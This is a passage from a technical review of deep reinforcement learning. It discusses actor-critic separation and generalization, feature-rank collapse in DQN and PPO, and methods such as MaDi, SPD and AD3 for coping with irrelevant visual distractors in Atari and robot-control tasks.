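In PPG, separating the actor and critic raised the level share in the actor's features from 70.0% to 75.5%, while in DCPG it made little difference (77.6% and 76.4%). Both algorithms train the actor's network to predict value even when the critic is separate, which may explain why the share didn't fall. Both still scored higher than PPO, so an agent can generalize well even when its level share is high and its actor is trained on value.

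To explain this, Garcin and colleagues split the value information in the features into two parts:

$$I(Z;V)=I(Z;V\mid L)+\big[I(Z;L)-I(Z;L\mid V)\big]$$

The first part is value information that holds within any level, for example, that being closer to a visible goal is better. The bracketed part is tied to particular levels, for example, that a black background means a short level. Raileanu and Fergus's argument is about the bracketed part.

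PPG trains the actor's network on value only once every 32 rounds of play, using the data from all 32. When Garcin and colleagues made these batches smaller but kept the amount of training the same, scores fell and the actor's network held less information about value. They conclude that large, varied batches teach the actor's network information about value that applies across levels. They infer this from the effect of batch size, and estimating $I(Z;V\mid L)$ would test it more directly.

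The newer results also suggest that DAAC may not need its advantage output. Garcin and colleagues' separate PPO learned well without one, and adding one made no noticeable difference to the scores. It used the numbers of passes that Raileanu and Fergus had chosen for DAAC, one for the actor and nine for the critic. DAAC's better scores than PPO may therefore come mostly from the separate critic and this schedule. The results in the two papers still differ on whether plain separation works, and the number of passes is one possible reason.

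Raileanu and Fergus's argument remains influential. For example, *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) adopts DAAC because of it.

*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) tested the effect of giving the critic and the actor the identity of the current environment. Giving the critic a separate output for each environment improved normalized training returns by 24.2% overall on one set of levels. Making an ordinary critic about five times larger did not produce a similar gain in a walking task. The critic evidently benefits from information about which environment it is in. But when the actor also received the environment's number, returns collapsed in both training and testing. Memorization alone can't explain this collapse, because an agent that had only memorized its training levels should still do well on them.

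### Training the features for other tasks

Garcin and colleagues next added a training objective to the actor's features, using MICo, dynamics prediction or data augmentation. MICo makes the distance between two states' features reflect the difference in their values. Dynamics prediction trains the features to capture how actions change the state. Data augmentation alters the training images without changing what they mean for the game. The table shows what percentage of the available level information the actor's features contain and how each method affected scores.

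| Added objective | Level share, PPO | Level share, PPG | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 52.3 | 75.5 | |
| MICo | 84.7 | 85.8 | generally worse |
| dynamics prediction | 61.3 | 71.2 | better in PPG, not in PPO |
| advantage prediction | 53.2 | 63.3 | no noticeable change |
| data augmentation | 54.3 | 74.9 | better in both |

MICo makes the actor's features more like those a critic needs, and scores fall. Dynamics prediction lowers the level share in PPG and helps there, but in PPO it raises the level share and doesn't help. These results fit the idea that level information harms the actor.

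The other two rows do not fit as well. Advantage prediction lowered the level share in PPG by 12 percentage points without a noticeable gain in scores, and data augmentation raised scores while hardly changing the share. Garcin and colleagues advise against objectives that increase the actor's level information. This seems a sensible precaution, but the level share doesn't reliably predict which objective will help.

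### The critic's influence on what the actor sees

The separate actor's extra value information needs an explanation, because the critic can influence the actor only through the advantage estimates. Each estimate combines terms of the form

$$\delta=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

Suppose an action earns no immediate reward and $V(s)$ is 5.0. If the critic values the next state at 5.4, $\delta$ is 0.39 and raises the action's probability, but if the critic values it at 4.8, $\delta$ is −0.20 and lowers the probability. The critic's errors can therefore change the policy, which changes the states the agent visits and the data both networks train on next.

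Garcin and colleagues consider two explanations. The agent may visit states that contain more information about value, or the actor's network may become better at extracting such information. To tell these apart, they divide the information in the features by the information in the observations:

$$C(Z;V)=\min\left(\frac{I(Z;V)}{I(O;V)},\,1\right)$$

The actor's share barely changed, from 89.3% with a shared network to 90.1% with separate ones, while the information in the observations increased. This supports the first explanation. The shares are approximate and capped at 1 because the method for measuring information sometimes underestimates it in complex images.

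The critic's objective seems to affect where the agent goes. Better play could also make observations more informative about value, and PPO with separate actor and critic networks did play better. But improved play can't explain every case, because applying MICo to the critic usually increased the value information in the observations while lowering PPO's score.

The critic's influence on data collection was generally harmful, but in PPO the advantage output appeared to counteract it. Adding the output alone had no noticeable effect, and applying MICo to the critic alone lowered the score. Using both raised the score sharply and reduced the value information in the observations. Garcin and colleagues suggest that some actor objectives may cancel the critic's influence.

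### What counts as a policy-gradient feature

When PPO's actor and critic share layers, the weight of the value error in the combined objective, $\alpha_V$, determines how strongly the critic shapes those layers. Garcin and colleagues set it to 0.5, while Schulman and colleagues used 1 in their Atari runs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if the critic's loss dominates, the shared features may become good for predicting value but poor for improving the policy. If the actor's loss dominates, the critic may become inaccurate and make training unstable.

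The critic's influence also depends on the scale of the rewards. If all rewards are ten times larger, a critic with the same relative accuracy has errors ten times larger and a squared error 100 times larger. The critic's loss can therefore affect two PPO agents with the same $\alpha_V$ to very different degrees, unless the software rescales the returns.

Where the network splits into actor and critic also affects how well the agent generalizes. Nafi, Ali and Hsu (2023), in *Analyzing the Sensitivity to Policy-Value Decoupling in Deep Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, compared four designs on Procgen in which the actor and critic shared all the convolutional layers, the first ten, the first five or none. The design with no shared layers also had DAAC's advantage output. Sharing ten layers gave the best overall results on new levels and sharing five did worse, so more separation isn't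 always better.

Full separation worked best in games with an explicit cue for value, such as the life bar in Plunder. Nafi and colleagues suggest that a policy that shares layers with the critic may rely too heavily on such a bar. One could test this by freezing the bar during play and comparing how much each design's score drops.

The benefit of separation also depends on the amount of data. *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) reports that separate networks don't always give a substantial gain unless the agent collects experience from many copies of the environment.

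Researchers comparing DQN and PPO therefore need to report how the PPO network divides into actor and critic and how heavily the value loss is weighted. In the maze, the features that Halvagal and colleagues attributed to PPO came from layers that also served a critic. To follow up Beylier and colleagues' Breakout result, researchers could train a separate PPO critic and show it the same frames as DQN. If the critic also attended mostly to the bricks, value prediction would be a likely cause of DQN's attention to them, because PPO has no replay buffer.

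## How training can reduce the number of distinct features

The last hidden layer of the standard Atari network has 512 units, but they may carry fewer than 512 distinct signals. If two units always rise and fall together, the second gives the output layer no additional information. The number of independent signals can shrink during training in both value-based and policy-gradient agents, and in the worst case the agent responds the same way to every screen.

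### Effective rank

To count the signals, researchers run a batch of inputs through the network and write the activity of the hidden units as a matrix $\Phi$, with one row per input and one column per unit. The singular values of this matrix, $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, measure how much of the activity lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank is the smallest number of singular values that together make up 99% of their sum:

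$$\mathrm{srank}(\Phi)=\min\Big\{k:\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{D}\sigma_i}\ge 0.99\Big\}$$

Here $D$ is the number of units. If the singular values are 10, 5, 1 and 0.1, their sum is 16.1. The first two make up 93% of it and the first three 99.4%, so the effective rank is 3. Some papers square the singular values first, which gives the weak directions less weight. The same four numbers then have an effective rank of 2, so values from different papers aren't directly comparable.

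A low rank limits which Q-values the output layer can produce. Suppose the layer before it has two units, and three screens produce the activities (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6). These are all multiples of (1, 2), so the rank is 1. If we ignore the constant that the output layer adds for each action, every action's Q-value on the second screen is twice its Q-value on the first, and its Q-value on the third is three times as large, so if "up" has a higher Q-value than "down" on one screen, it does on all three.

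The network can still tell the three screens apart. A single direction in its activity could encode every possible height of the ball. Effective rank measures how many independent ways the activity varies, but it doesn't identify which objects cause the variation.

### Learning from its own estimates

DQN computes its targets with an older copy of its own network, which is called bootstrapping. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) argue in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this lowers the rank of the network's features. Gradient descent strengthens strong directions faster than weak ones, so a network trained on a target for a limited time reproduces the main pattern better than the details. Further training can recover the details if the target is fixed, but with bootstrapping a copy of the simplified network helps produce the next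 target, which can then lose those details too.

Suppose each round of training preserves 99% of a strong pattern and 80% of a weak one. If the network trained only on its own previous output, ten rounds would leave 90% of the strong pattern and 11% of the weak one. Real targets also include rewards, which restore some of the detail, so the rank can rise between rounds. Kumar and colleagues proved versions of this argument for two simplified models of a network. In one of them, the rank starts to fall when the value estimates are nearly correct, because the targets then hardly differ from the network's previous output.

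They tested the idea on DQN agents that learned offline, from a fixed collection of recorded Atari play. After an initial period, the effective rank fell, often to between 20 and 100 out of 512, and scores generally fell with it. A dataset four times as large didn't prevent this.

In online training, making more updates than DQN's usual one per four steps of play made the rank fall further and the agents play worse. Those agents had also trained more in total, but when compared after equal numbers of updates, the agents that reused their data more still had the lower rank in four of five games.

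To isolate the effect of bootstrapping, Kumar and colleagues trained networks to estimate the value of a fixed policy on five Atari games. The rank fell with bootstrapped targets, but rose and then levelled off when the targets were the discounted sums of the rewards recorded in the data. In a small grid world, where the correct Q-values are known, training directly on those values also kept the rank much higher than bootstrapping did.

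In the grid world, the researchers also tried to compute the correct Q-values as a weighted sum of the learned features, and the error grew as the rank fell. By the end of training, the features no longer separated the states well enough for a linear output layer to produce the correct Q-values.

If the falling rank causes the poor scores, preventing the fall should improve them. Kumar and colleagues added a penalty of $\sigma_{\max}^2-\sigma_{\min}^2$, which pushes the largest and smallest singular values closer together. Offline, the penalty improved DQN in all 16 games they tested, by a median of 74.5%. Online, with more updates per step, it improved Rainbow by a median of 20.6% but made DQN 11.5% worse. They acknowledge that the penalty addresses a symptom rather than its cause.

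### Correlated features in DQN

A year earlier, Mavrin, Yao and Kong (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decorrelation*, had approached the same redundancy through pairs of units. Their penalty is the average squared covariance over all pairs:

$$\frac{2}{d^2-d}\sum_{i>j}\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_i,\phi_j)^2$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the activity of unit $i$, and $d=512$ gives 130,816 pairs. In ordinary DQN, this quantity grew for the first six million frames and then levelled off. With the penalty, it was low and flat from about two million frames onward.

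The agents played 49 Atari games for 20 million frames, with three runs per game. The penalty raised DQN's median score from 50% to 70%, on a scale where 100% is human performance. DQN did better with the penalty in 39 games, about as well in four and worse in six. QR-DQN did better with it in 34 games and worse in five.

It is less certain that the agents improved because their features became more distinct. Covariance depends on the scale of the units' activity as well as on how closely the units vary together. Halving all activity would cut the penalty to a sixteenth, and doubling the output weights would then restore the original Q-values, but the units would be as redundant as before.

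Low covariance between features doesn't guarantee good play. In two of three runs on the game Bowling, ordinary DQN's features had almost no covariance, yet the agents played worse than random. Mavrin and colleagues interpret those features as nearly independent but useless. Units that barely respond to any input would also have almost no covariance.

### The same action in every state

PPO's actor doesn't try to match its own earlier value estimates, so bootstrapping can't affect it in the same direct way. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) found that the actor's rank often falls anyway. They trained PPO with separate actor and critic networks on six Atari games and four simulated robotics tasks, running each robotics task with two types of hidden unit. The actor's rank (computed from squared singular values) fell in five of the six games and seven of the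 eight robotics settings. Performance eventually collapsed in three of the games and three of the four robotics tasks.

As the agent improves, it visits new states, and the network must keep adapting to them. When Moalla and colleagues increased the number of passes PPO makes over each batch, the actor's rank fell sooner. In the game Phoenix, the critic's rank was still high when the actor collapsed, so a failing critic didn't cause the collapse.

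The Atari networks use ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. A unit that outputs zero for every screen is called dead. In the collapsed agents, the units of the last hidden layer had died, so the actor's output depended only on its constant terms. The agent chose among its actions almost at random, with the same probabilities on every screen. Measuring the policy's average randomness, a common check, wouldn't reveal this, because the average can be just as high for an agent whose action probabilities change from screen to screen.

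PPO's clipping is meant to prevent such drastic policy changes, but it limits the probability ratio separately for each state. This works if an update for one state has little effect on the others. When few feature directions remain, the states share them, so an update for one state also changes the policy in the others.

Moalla and colleagues illustrate this with two states and a single working unit. In a version with invented numbers, the unit's activity is 1 on screen A and 2 on screen B. The policy starts by giving "up" and "down" a probability of 50% each, and "up" has a positive advantage on both screens. Clipping stops a screen's updates once the probability of "up" there reaches 1.2 times its original value, or 60%. Each update for either screen raises the probability of "up" on both. Screen B reaches 60% first, and its own updates stop. The updates for A continue until A also reaches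 60%, by which time B is at 69%, a ratio of 1.38, which is beyond the clipping limit.

In the trained agents, ratios went furthest past the lower limit when the rank was very low. At higher ranks, the ratios and the rank were not clearly related. Moalla and colleagues therefore limit their causal claim mainly to the period around the collapse. By then, the network has also lost much of its ability to learn new outputs, so it doesn't recover with further training.

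The most consistent remedy tested, Proximal Feature Optimization, penalizes differences between the inputs to the updated policy's hidden units and those in the policy that collected the batch. This limits how much the features can change, whereas clipping depends only on the output probabilities. With the penalty, the actor's features had a higher rank, fewer of its units were dead, and performance no longer collapsed in Phoenix or NameThisGame. Adjusting the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, raised the rank on Atari but didn't reliably prevent collapse.

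Sharing layers between actor and critic helped in those two games, although it lowered the highest ranks. In Gravitar, where rewards are rare, sharing made the rank and the score collapse. To test whether rare rewards were responsible, the researchers randomly hid 90% of the rewards in Phoenix, and sharing became harmful there too. Garcin and colleagues found that separate networks worked better for PPO on Procgen, so the best design seems to depend on how much training signal the critic gets.

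In value-based learning, distinctions can disappear from the targets, which leaves less training pressure on the network to keep them. In PPO's actor, the units that encode distinctions stop responding. PPO's critic can also lose distinctions from its targets, because it learns in part from its own estimates. Heavy reuse of data makes both problems worse, and it still causes problems in newer algorithms. In *R2R2* (2026), the feature rank of TD7, an actor-critic algorithm for continuous control, collapsed on a simulated running task with 20 updates per step. Adding an objective that discouraged redundant features kept the rank higher.

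### Why a higher rank isn't always better

Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*, tested whether effective rank predicts performance in general. When they used one algorithm and a narrow range of settings, offline agents with a higher rank scored higher on Atari. When they included more models and a wider range of settings, the correlation disappeared. Some agents with a collapsed rank scored as well as the best agents from the narrower experiment, and some with a high rank played badly.

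The type of hidden unit explains part of this. Across 256 configurations on Asterix and Gravitar, rank and score were strongly correlated in networks with ReLU units but not in those with tanh units, whose output varies smoothly between −1 and 1. Switching from ReLU to tanh raised the final rank by about 67 without reliably improving play. Dead units limit the rank, since a layer of 512 units with 500 dead ones can't have a rank above 12. The correlation in ReLU networks may therefore come largely from agents with many dead units.

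Gulcehre and colleagues also question the role of bootstrapping. In DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D tasks, agents with tanh units learned from bootstrapped targets without a collapse. Behaviour cloning, which imitates recorded actions without bootstrapping, did lead to a collapse when the learning rate was high. Bootstrapping is therefore neither necessary for a collapse nor enough to cause one, although the experiments of Kumar and colleagues show that changing only the targets can change the rank.

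With normal settings, behaviour cloning had a much higher rank than DQN on Atari but lower scores. In six games, DQN also kept a larger share of its normal score when the researchers shifted or rescaled the image during play. Its area under the robustness curve averaged 2.04 for shifts and 1.60 for rescaling, compared with 1.26 and 0.87 for behaviour cloning. The two methods learn from different objectives, so the difference in rank may not explain the difference in robustness. But the result shows that an agent with more independent features can be less robust to irrelevant changes. Merging states can also be useful, as when DQN represented equivalent positions in the maze alike.

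The timing of a fall in rank also matters. In offline DQN, the rank dropped to a single digit within the first few updates without harming performance. It then rose as the agent learned more complex behaviour, and in some runs collapsed again late in training, when many units died and the score often fell. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) shows how easy it is to confuse these stages when measuring rank. In 204 of its 234 runs of soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm, the critic's rank was highest before any training. On the HalfCheetah task, the rank fell little once learning had begun, even though about three quarters of the units were nearly inactive.

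DQN's rank doesn't always fall, either. In *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it rose from about 107 to 119 out of 128 on a simplified version of Breakout. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) reports that in PQN, a relative of DQN, the rank of the deeper convolutional layers fell over 200 million Atari frames, even though fewer than 8% of the units in the last hidden layer were dead.

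For Atari, Moalla and colleagues consider single-digit ranks dangerous and suggest this may be related to the number of actions, which is eight or more in their games. Pong needs fewer actions. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a PPO agent that played Pong with convolutional layers frozen at their random starting weights. Only three units were active in the next, fully connected layer, so its rank was at most 3, yet the agent reached a margin of 19.2 points out of a possible 21.

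Two of the three units helped separate "up", "down" and "stay". The third by itself carried almost no information about the action but correlated with the value estimate, and the paper classifies it as a value unit. Removing it cut the margin from 19.4 to 7.4. The critic doesn't choose moves during play, so this unit must also influence the policy output, probably in combination with the other two.

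Penalties that raise the rank continue to produce good results. *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026) uses a penalty that spreads activity evenly across all directions. On ten Atari games, this raised the rank, reduced the share of inactive units and improved the rewards. All three changed together, so it is unclear whether the extra directions themselves improved play.

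Effective rank also does not show how many of the remaining directions affect the agent's actions. *Mind the Phase* (2026), a study of walking robots, therefore also measures the rank of the policy's Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input. A network could have a high feature rank and a low Jacobian rank if its policy ignored most of its features. For an Atari agent, the Jacobian rank would estimate how many independent kinds of small change to the screen can alter the policy's output.

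## Irrelevant distractors: video backgrounds and a second ball

The PPO agents whose features had collapsed responded the same way to every screen. An agent can also fail by responding to things that have nothing to do with its task, such as traffic moving behind a game of Pong. A distractor is an input that varies but carries no information the agent needs. Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues (2024), in *MaDi*, define this for single pixels. Take a state $\hat s$ and any state $s$ that differs from it only in one pixel. The pixel is a distractor in $\hat s$ if, for every such $s$ and every action $a$,

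$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi^*(a\mid\hat s)\quad\text{and}\quad Q^*(s,a)=Q^*(\hat s,a)$$

where $\pi^*$ and $Q^*$ are the policy and Q-values of a perfect player. Because of the second condition, the bricks in Breakout, which help to predict the score, are not distractors.

An agent has a chance to learn to ignore a distractor that is present in training, but not one that first appears at test. Some distractors also look much like the objects that matter, and the agent may need something other than appearance to tell them apart.

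| | Present in training | First appears at test |
|---|---|---|
| Unlike the task's objects | driving videos behind Atari games | new videos behind a robot that trained on a plain background |
| Like the task's objects | a second ball in Pong, a second robot on the screen | the fake ball that an adversarial attack drew in a Pong frame |

### Driving videos behind Atari games

Some Atari games have less than 100 kilobytes of program code, and their images are far simpler than camera footage. In *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018) wanted a test closer to the real world that would still run fast. They replaced every pure black pixel of a game frame with the matching pixel of a driving video. The video frames played in order, so the background moved naturally. Training and testing used the same set of 840 videos, so the agents could in principle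 learn to ignore them.

The researchers trained DQN, A2C, PPO and ACKTR on 16 games, mostly ones with black backgrounds. ACKTR is a relative of A2C that limits how far each update can move the policy. All four algorithms received the usual stack of gray frames and used the same convolutional layers. Each ran with five random seeds.

Zhang and colleagues published the scores as learning curves. In some games the agents failed completely with the videos, while in others their scores dropped only a little. In four games, the researchers also tried a background of random noise that changed with every frame. The agents generally did best with the black background, worse with noise and worst with video. In Amidar, noise hardly affected ACKTR and PPO, but video lowered their scores drastically. In Beam Rider, none of the algorithms found a good policy with either noise or video.

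The result in Amidar suggests that an unpredictable background is not enough to cause the problem. A likely reason is that noise mostly cancels out when averaged over neighbouring pixels. A first-layer filter covers 64 pixels of each frame, and averaging 64 independent random values shrinks their standard deviation to an eighth. Neighbouring pixels of a video usually brighten and darken together, so averaging them removes much less of the variation.

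An agent that scores well in front of a video has not necessarily learned to filter the video out, because it may not be using the image at all. Zhang and colleagues also put videos behind simulated robots that had to run or swim, and the agents' performance dropped little. When the researchers then replaced the entire camera image with noise, PPO and A2C still learned policies as good as before. These agents had learned a sequence of movements that worked without any information from the image, and the researchers suspect that some Atari agents do the same. To rule this out, an experimenter has to show that the agent fails when the image contains no useful information.

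A large loss in score also has more than one possible cause. The background may distract the agent, or it may hide the ball, because the frames are grayscale and a white ball can vanish in front of a bright sky. If the ball is hidden, the agent lacks information that filtering can't recover. Leaving a black margin around each object would separate the two causes, but the researchers didn't try this.

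### Backgrounds, colours and camera angles

Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021), in *The Distracting Control Suite*, varied several kinds of distractor separately. They used six tasks with simulated bodies, such as a walking robot, a pole on a cart and a ball that the agent must catch in a cup. The physics stayed the same, and only the picture changed:

- For backgrounds, they showed up to 60 videos behind the scene.
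- For colours, they changed the red, green and blue values of every body, by at most a share $\beta$ of the full range.
- For the camera, they changed its angle and distance. At an intensity of 0.2, the angles varied by up to 18 degrees and the distance from 0.9 to 1.3 times the usual one.

Each distractor could stay fixed for a whole episode or change smoothly from frame to frame.

The agents used SAC (soft actor-critic) or QT-Opt. In SAC, a critic learns Q-values from a replay buffer and an actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. QT-Opt is a value-based method for continuous movements. It also learns Q-values, but it has no actor and instead searches for the action with the highest Q-value. The best versions of both methods cropped the training images at random. RAD crops each image once, while DrQ crops it twice and averages the value estimates. Without cropping, both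 SAC and QT-Opt did poorly even on plain backgrounds.

In the first experiment, the agents trained without distractors and saw them only at test time. Backgrounds lowered scores the most. The top agents lost half their score when a video was blended into the normal background at less than 10% opacity. Camera distractors halved the score at an intensity of 0.2, while colour distractors did so only at 0.6. Moving and static distractors had the same effect.

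In the second experiment, the agents also trained with the distractors, which helped a great deal with backgrounds, somewhat with the camera, and hardly at all with colours. With four moving videos at full strength, QT-Opt with RAD kept 87% of its normal score and SAC with RAD kept 75%. With still pictures from the same videos, they kept only 60% and 41%. Stone and colleagues suggest that the moving videos gave the agents more variety to learn from. Adding more training videos lowered the scores on those videos and raised the scores on new ones, but only up to a point.

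They did not test why training helped with backgrounds and not with colours. One reason is probably that the agents already coped with mild colour changes, which left little to gain. At intensities of 0.1 and 0.2, QT-Opt with RAD kept 91% to 97% of its score. A modest colour change leaves edges and shapes intact, so a network that relies on them may need no extra training. A plain background, by contrast, never varies, so nothing in training pushes the network to reduce its response to that part of the image until videos are added.

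This doesn't explain why training failed to help with strong colour changes, where the agents had plenty to gain. Strong colour changes may destroy information, whereas a video background leaves the body's own pixels unchanged. At an intensity of 0.6, a body can take on almost any colour, including the colour of whatever is behind it.

The researchers then combined all the distractors during both training and testing. The "easy" setting used four videos and intensities of 0.1, and the "medium" setting used eight videos and intensities of 0.2. The table gives average scores over the six tasks, out of a maximum of 1,000.

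| Distractors | SAC + RAD | SAC + DrQ | QT-Opt + RAD | QT-Opt + DrQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 836 | 808 | 820 | 801 |
| easy, fixed | 182 | 166 | 317 | 299 |
| easy, moving | 270 | 199 | 343 | 265 |
| medium, fixed | 113 | 126 | 165 | 170 |
| medium, moving | 89 | 89 | 103 | 102 |

Combining the camera, colour and video distractions lowered scores more than their separate effects would suggest. In the easy setting with moving distractors, QT-Opt with RAD kept 80% of its score with the camera changes alone, 97% with the colours alone and 87% with the videos alone. Multiplying these gives 68%, but the agent kept 42% with all three at once. In the medium setting with moving distractors, the agents barely beat "blind" agents whose camera pointed away from the scene.

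### A second ball in Pong

A video background looks nothing like a ball, so a network can learn to ignore it by its appearance. Beylier and colleagues tested a distractor that looked and moved like the real ball. They built three versions of their own Pong game and trained 50 A2C agents on each.

The first version was ordinary Pong. The second added another ball, which bounced off the walls and both paddles but never affected the score. In the third version, the agent received +1 each time its paddle hit the second ball and −1 each time it missed that ball. Scoring for the first ball was the same in all three versions. Both balls started in the middle and moved towards the same side, one upwards and one downwards, so the agent had to choose which to hit first.

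The researchers followed ten agents per version through training, using the attention profile from their Breakout study. The agents attended first to the displayed scores, then to the balls, then to the opponent's paddle and finally to their own paddle. The last shift coincided with better play. Early in training, the profiles were nearly the same for objects that looked alike, and the differences grew with training.

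By the end, agents in the second version attended mostly to the rewarded ball but still somewhat to the worthless one. Agents in the third version attended mostly to the second ball. This makes sense given the rewards, since hitting the second ball earned a point immediately, while hitting the first earned one only if the opponent then missed. The profiles of the two groups were almost completely separate ($R=0.97$, where 1 is complete separation), and other saliency methods showed the same preferences.

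The researchers tested whether attention matched behaviour by giving 20 agents per version 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. The agents most often went for the ball that had received more attention. Those from the second version usually chose the rewarded ball, but sometimes played the one that had never earned them a reward.

This is better evidence of reliance than the profiles alone, because an agent that only needed to tell the balls apart would also have to process both. The balls were not easy to tell apart, because the agents saw the game in gray. One ball was nearly white (236, 236, 236) and the other yellow (255, 255, 0), but the usual conversion gives the yellow ball a brightness of $0.299\times255+0.587\times255=226$, only 10 levels below the other. The agents may therefore have made some of the wrong choices because they confused the two balls, although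 the opponent's paddle offered another clue, since the program always moved it towards the height of the first ball.

The small difference in brightness also weakens one of the controls. The researchers trained 20 more agents per version with the balls' colours swapped and found the same preferences. They conclude that the agents did not rely on colour, but the swap changed the network's input by only 10 levels out of 255.

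The second and third versions also differ in how the second ball moves, not just in the reward. In the third, the ball passes through the opponent's paddle instead of bouncing off it. In a separate experiment, speeding up the ball made agents attend more to their own paddle, so a change in how objects move can shift attention even if the rewards stay the same. The different rewards are still the most plausible reason for such a large difference between the groups, but testing a version that changed only the rewards would settle whether they are the cause.

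### Why reward removes distractors slowly

Reward tells an agent that an outcome was good or bad, but not which pixels were irrelevant to it. A simple model shows how weak the resulting pressure is. Suppose a critic estimates the return $G$ as $wx+ud$, where $x$ is a useful input, $d$ is a distractor, and $w$ and $u$ are weights. The distractor averages zero and is unrelated to everything else, so the best value of $u$ is zero. The average slope of the squared error with respect to $u$ is

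$$\frac{\partial}{\partial u}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(G-wx-ud)^2\big]=2u\,\mathbb{E}[d^2]$$

If the distractor never varies in training, $d$ is always zero and so is the slope. The weight therefore keeps its initial value, which does no harm until the distractor appears at test.

If the distractor does vary, the slope pushes $u$ towards zero, but the push weakens as $u$ shrinks. Suppose $d$ and the remaining error in the return both have a standard deviation of 1, and $u$ is 0.1. The average slope is then 0.2. An estimate from a batch of 32 independent samples has a random error of about $2/\sqrt{32}=0.35$, so more than a quarter of the updates move $u$ away from zero. If $u$ is 0.01, it takes about 100 times as many samples to distinguish the push from the noise equally well. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a batch may contain far fewer independent samples than its size suggests.

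A policy-gradient agent has a similar problem because its advantage estimates are also noisy. In the two-ball game, the agent loses a point for chasing the worthless ball only when doing so makes it miss the other one. When it has time to hit both, it gets no signal that one of the hits was pointless.

Each of the remedies below gives the network information about irrelevance that the reward doesn't provide directly.

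### Learning which pixels to hide

MaDi places a small network, the Masker, in front of a SAC agent, adding about 0.2% to the agent's parameters. For each pixel of each frame, the Masker outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the agent receives the frame with each pixel multiplied by its number. The Masker is trained along with the agent, whereas Shi and colleagues fitted their masks to PPO and A2C agents that were already trained.

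The Masker has no objective of its own. It learns from the critic's error, which grows if the Masker hides something the critic needs. That protects the relevant pixels but gives no reason to hide the others. Grooten and colleagues therefore mixed the training frames with random photographs, in equal parts:

$$o'=0.5\,o+0.5\,x$$

Here $o$ is the original frame and $x$ is the photograph. When a stored frame is reused with a different photograph, an irrelevant pixel changes but the correct Q-value doesn't. Hiding that pixel makes the critic's input more consistent and reduces the critic's error.

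The agents trained for 500,000 steps on plain backgrounds and were then tested on backgrounds from 100 unseen videos, with the ground removed from the picture. The table shows their average scores on six tasks.

| | No mask | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|
| Original frames only | 175 | 183 |
| Photographs mixed in | 481 | 664 |

The mask made almost no difference by itself. This fits the simple model, because training creates no pressure to hide a background that never varies. The photographs alone produced most of the improvement, and adding the mask increased it substantially, though unevenly across tasks. In the ball-in-cup task, the mask raised the score from 327 to 758, but in one of the walking tasks it lowered the score slightly, from 526 to 504.

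The researchers also tested MaDi on a real robot arm that had to point its camera at a red dot on a monitor. With videos playing on the monitor, MaDi earned 0.74 points per step near the end of an episode, compared with 0.47 for the same method without a mask and 0.32 for plain SAC. On a plain screen MaDi earned 1.95, so the videos still cut its reward by more than half.

The Masker processes one frame at a time, so it can only hide distractors it can recognize by appearance or position. It could learn to hide a yellow ball if its input were in colour. But if a distractor is an exact copy of the agent's body, a single frame doesn't show which of the two responds to the agent's actions.

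### Prediction and contrast

Other methods add an objective based on the images themselves. In contrastive learning, the network learns to give two altered versions of the same image similar representations, and different images dissimilar ones. CURL combines this with SAC. The approach is vulnerable to video backgrounds because the background alone may be enough to tell two images apart, so the network can satisfy the objective by encoding the distractor.

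Kim, Ha and Kim (2025), in *Self-Predictive Dynamics for Generalization of Vision-based Reinforcement Learning*, use prediction instead. Their method, SPD, makes a slightly altered and a heavily altered copy of each image. A shift of a few pixels is a slight alteration, while a change of colours is a heavy one. The network then learns from several tasks:

1. It makes the representations of the two copies so similar that a second network cannot tell which is which.
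2. It infers the agent's action from the representations of two successive images, one slightly and one heavily altered.
3. It uses the inferred action to predict the next representation.

The second task favours features that change when the agent acts. Encoding a passing car in the background doesn't help, because the car gives no information about which way the agent moved its leg.

The researchers compared SPD with methods published up to 2021, all based on SAC. They used two moving backgrounds, one with coloured circles and one with driving videos. The table shows their published scores averaged over five tasks, with three seeds each. PAD also learns to infer actions, and keeps adjusting its network during the test.

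| Training background | Test background | SAC | DrQ | CURL | PAD | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| circles | circles | 173 | 351 | 478 | 453 | 602 |
| videos | videos | 118 | 93 | 316 | 70 | 590 |
| circles | videos | 72 | 278 | 315 | 442 | 529 |

SPD had the highest average in every row, but it used both slight and heavy alterations, while CURL used only slight ones. The heavy alterations may account for much of SPD's lead, because the photographs in MaDi had a large effect on their own. We therefore can't conclude from these averages that prediction is better than contrast.

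In the last two rows, DrQ and PAD did far better on the background videos after training with moving circles than after training with the videos themselves. This seems to conflict with Stone and colleagues' finding that training with background videos helped, but their comparison agents had trained on plain backgrounds. The circles may have given the agents practice in ignoring a background without making the task too hard to learn in 500,000 steps. Training with a distractor can therefore hurt as well as help, and a milder one can be the better choice when training time is short.

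### Separating what the agent controls

In *AD3*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) designed a method for handling distractors that look like the agent's own body. In their hardest tests, the screen showed a second robot of the same kind, which replayed recorded movements and could not be influenced by the agent.

AD3 learns a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change, and trains the policy on predicted experience. The model splits the hidden state of the scene into a part $z^+$ that matters for the task and a part $z^-$ that doesn't:

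$$z^+_{t+1}\sim T_+(\cdot\mid z^+_t,a_t)\qquad z^-_{t+1}\sim T_-(\cdot\mid z^-_t,a^-_t)$$

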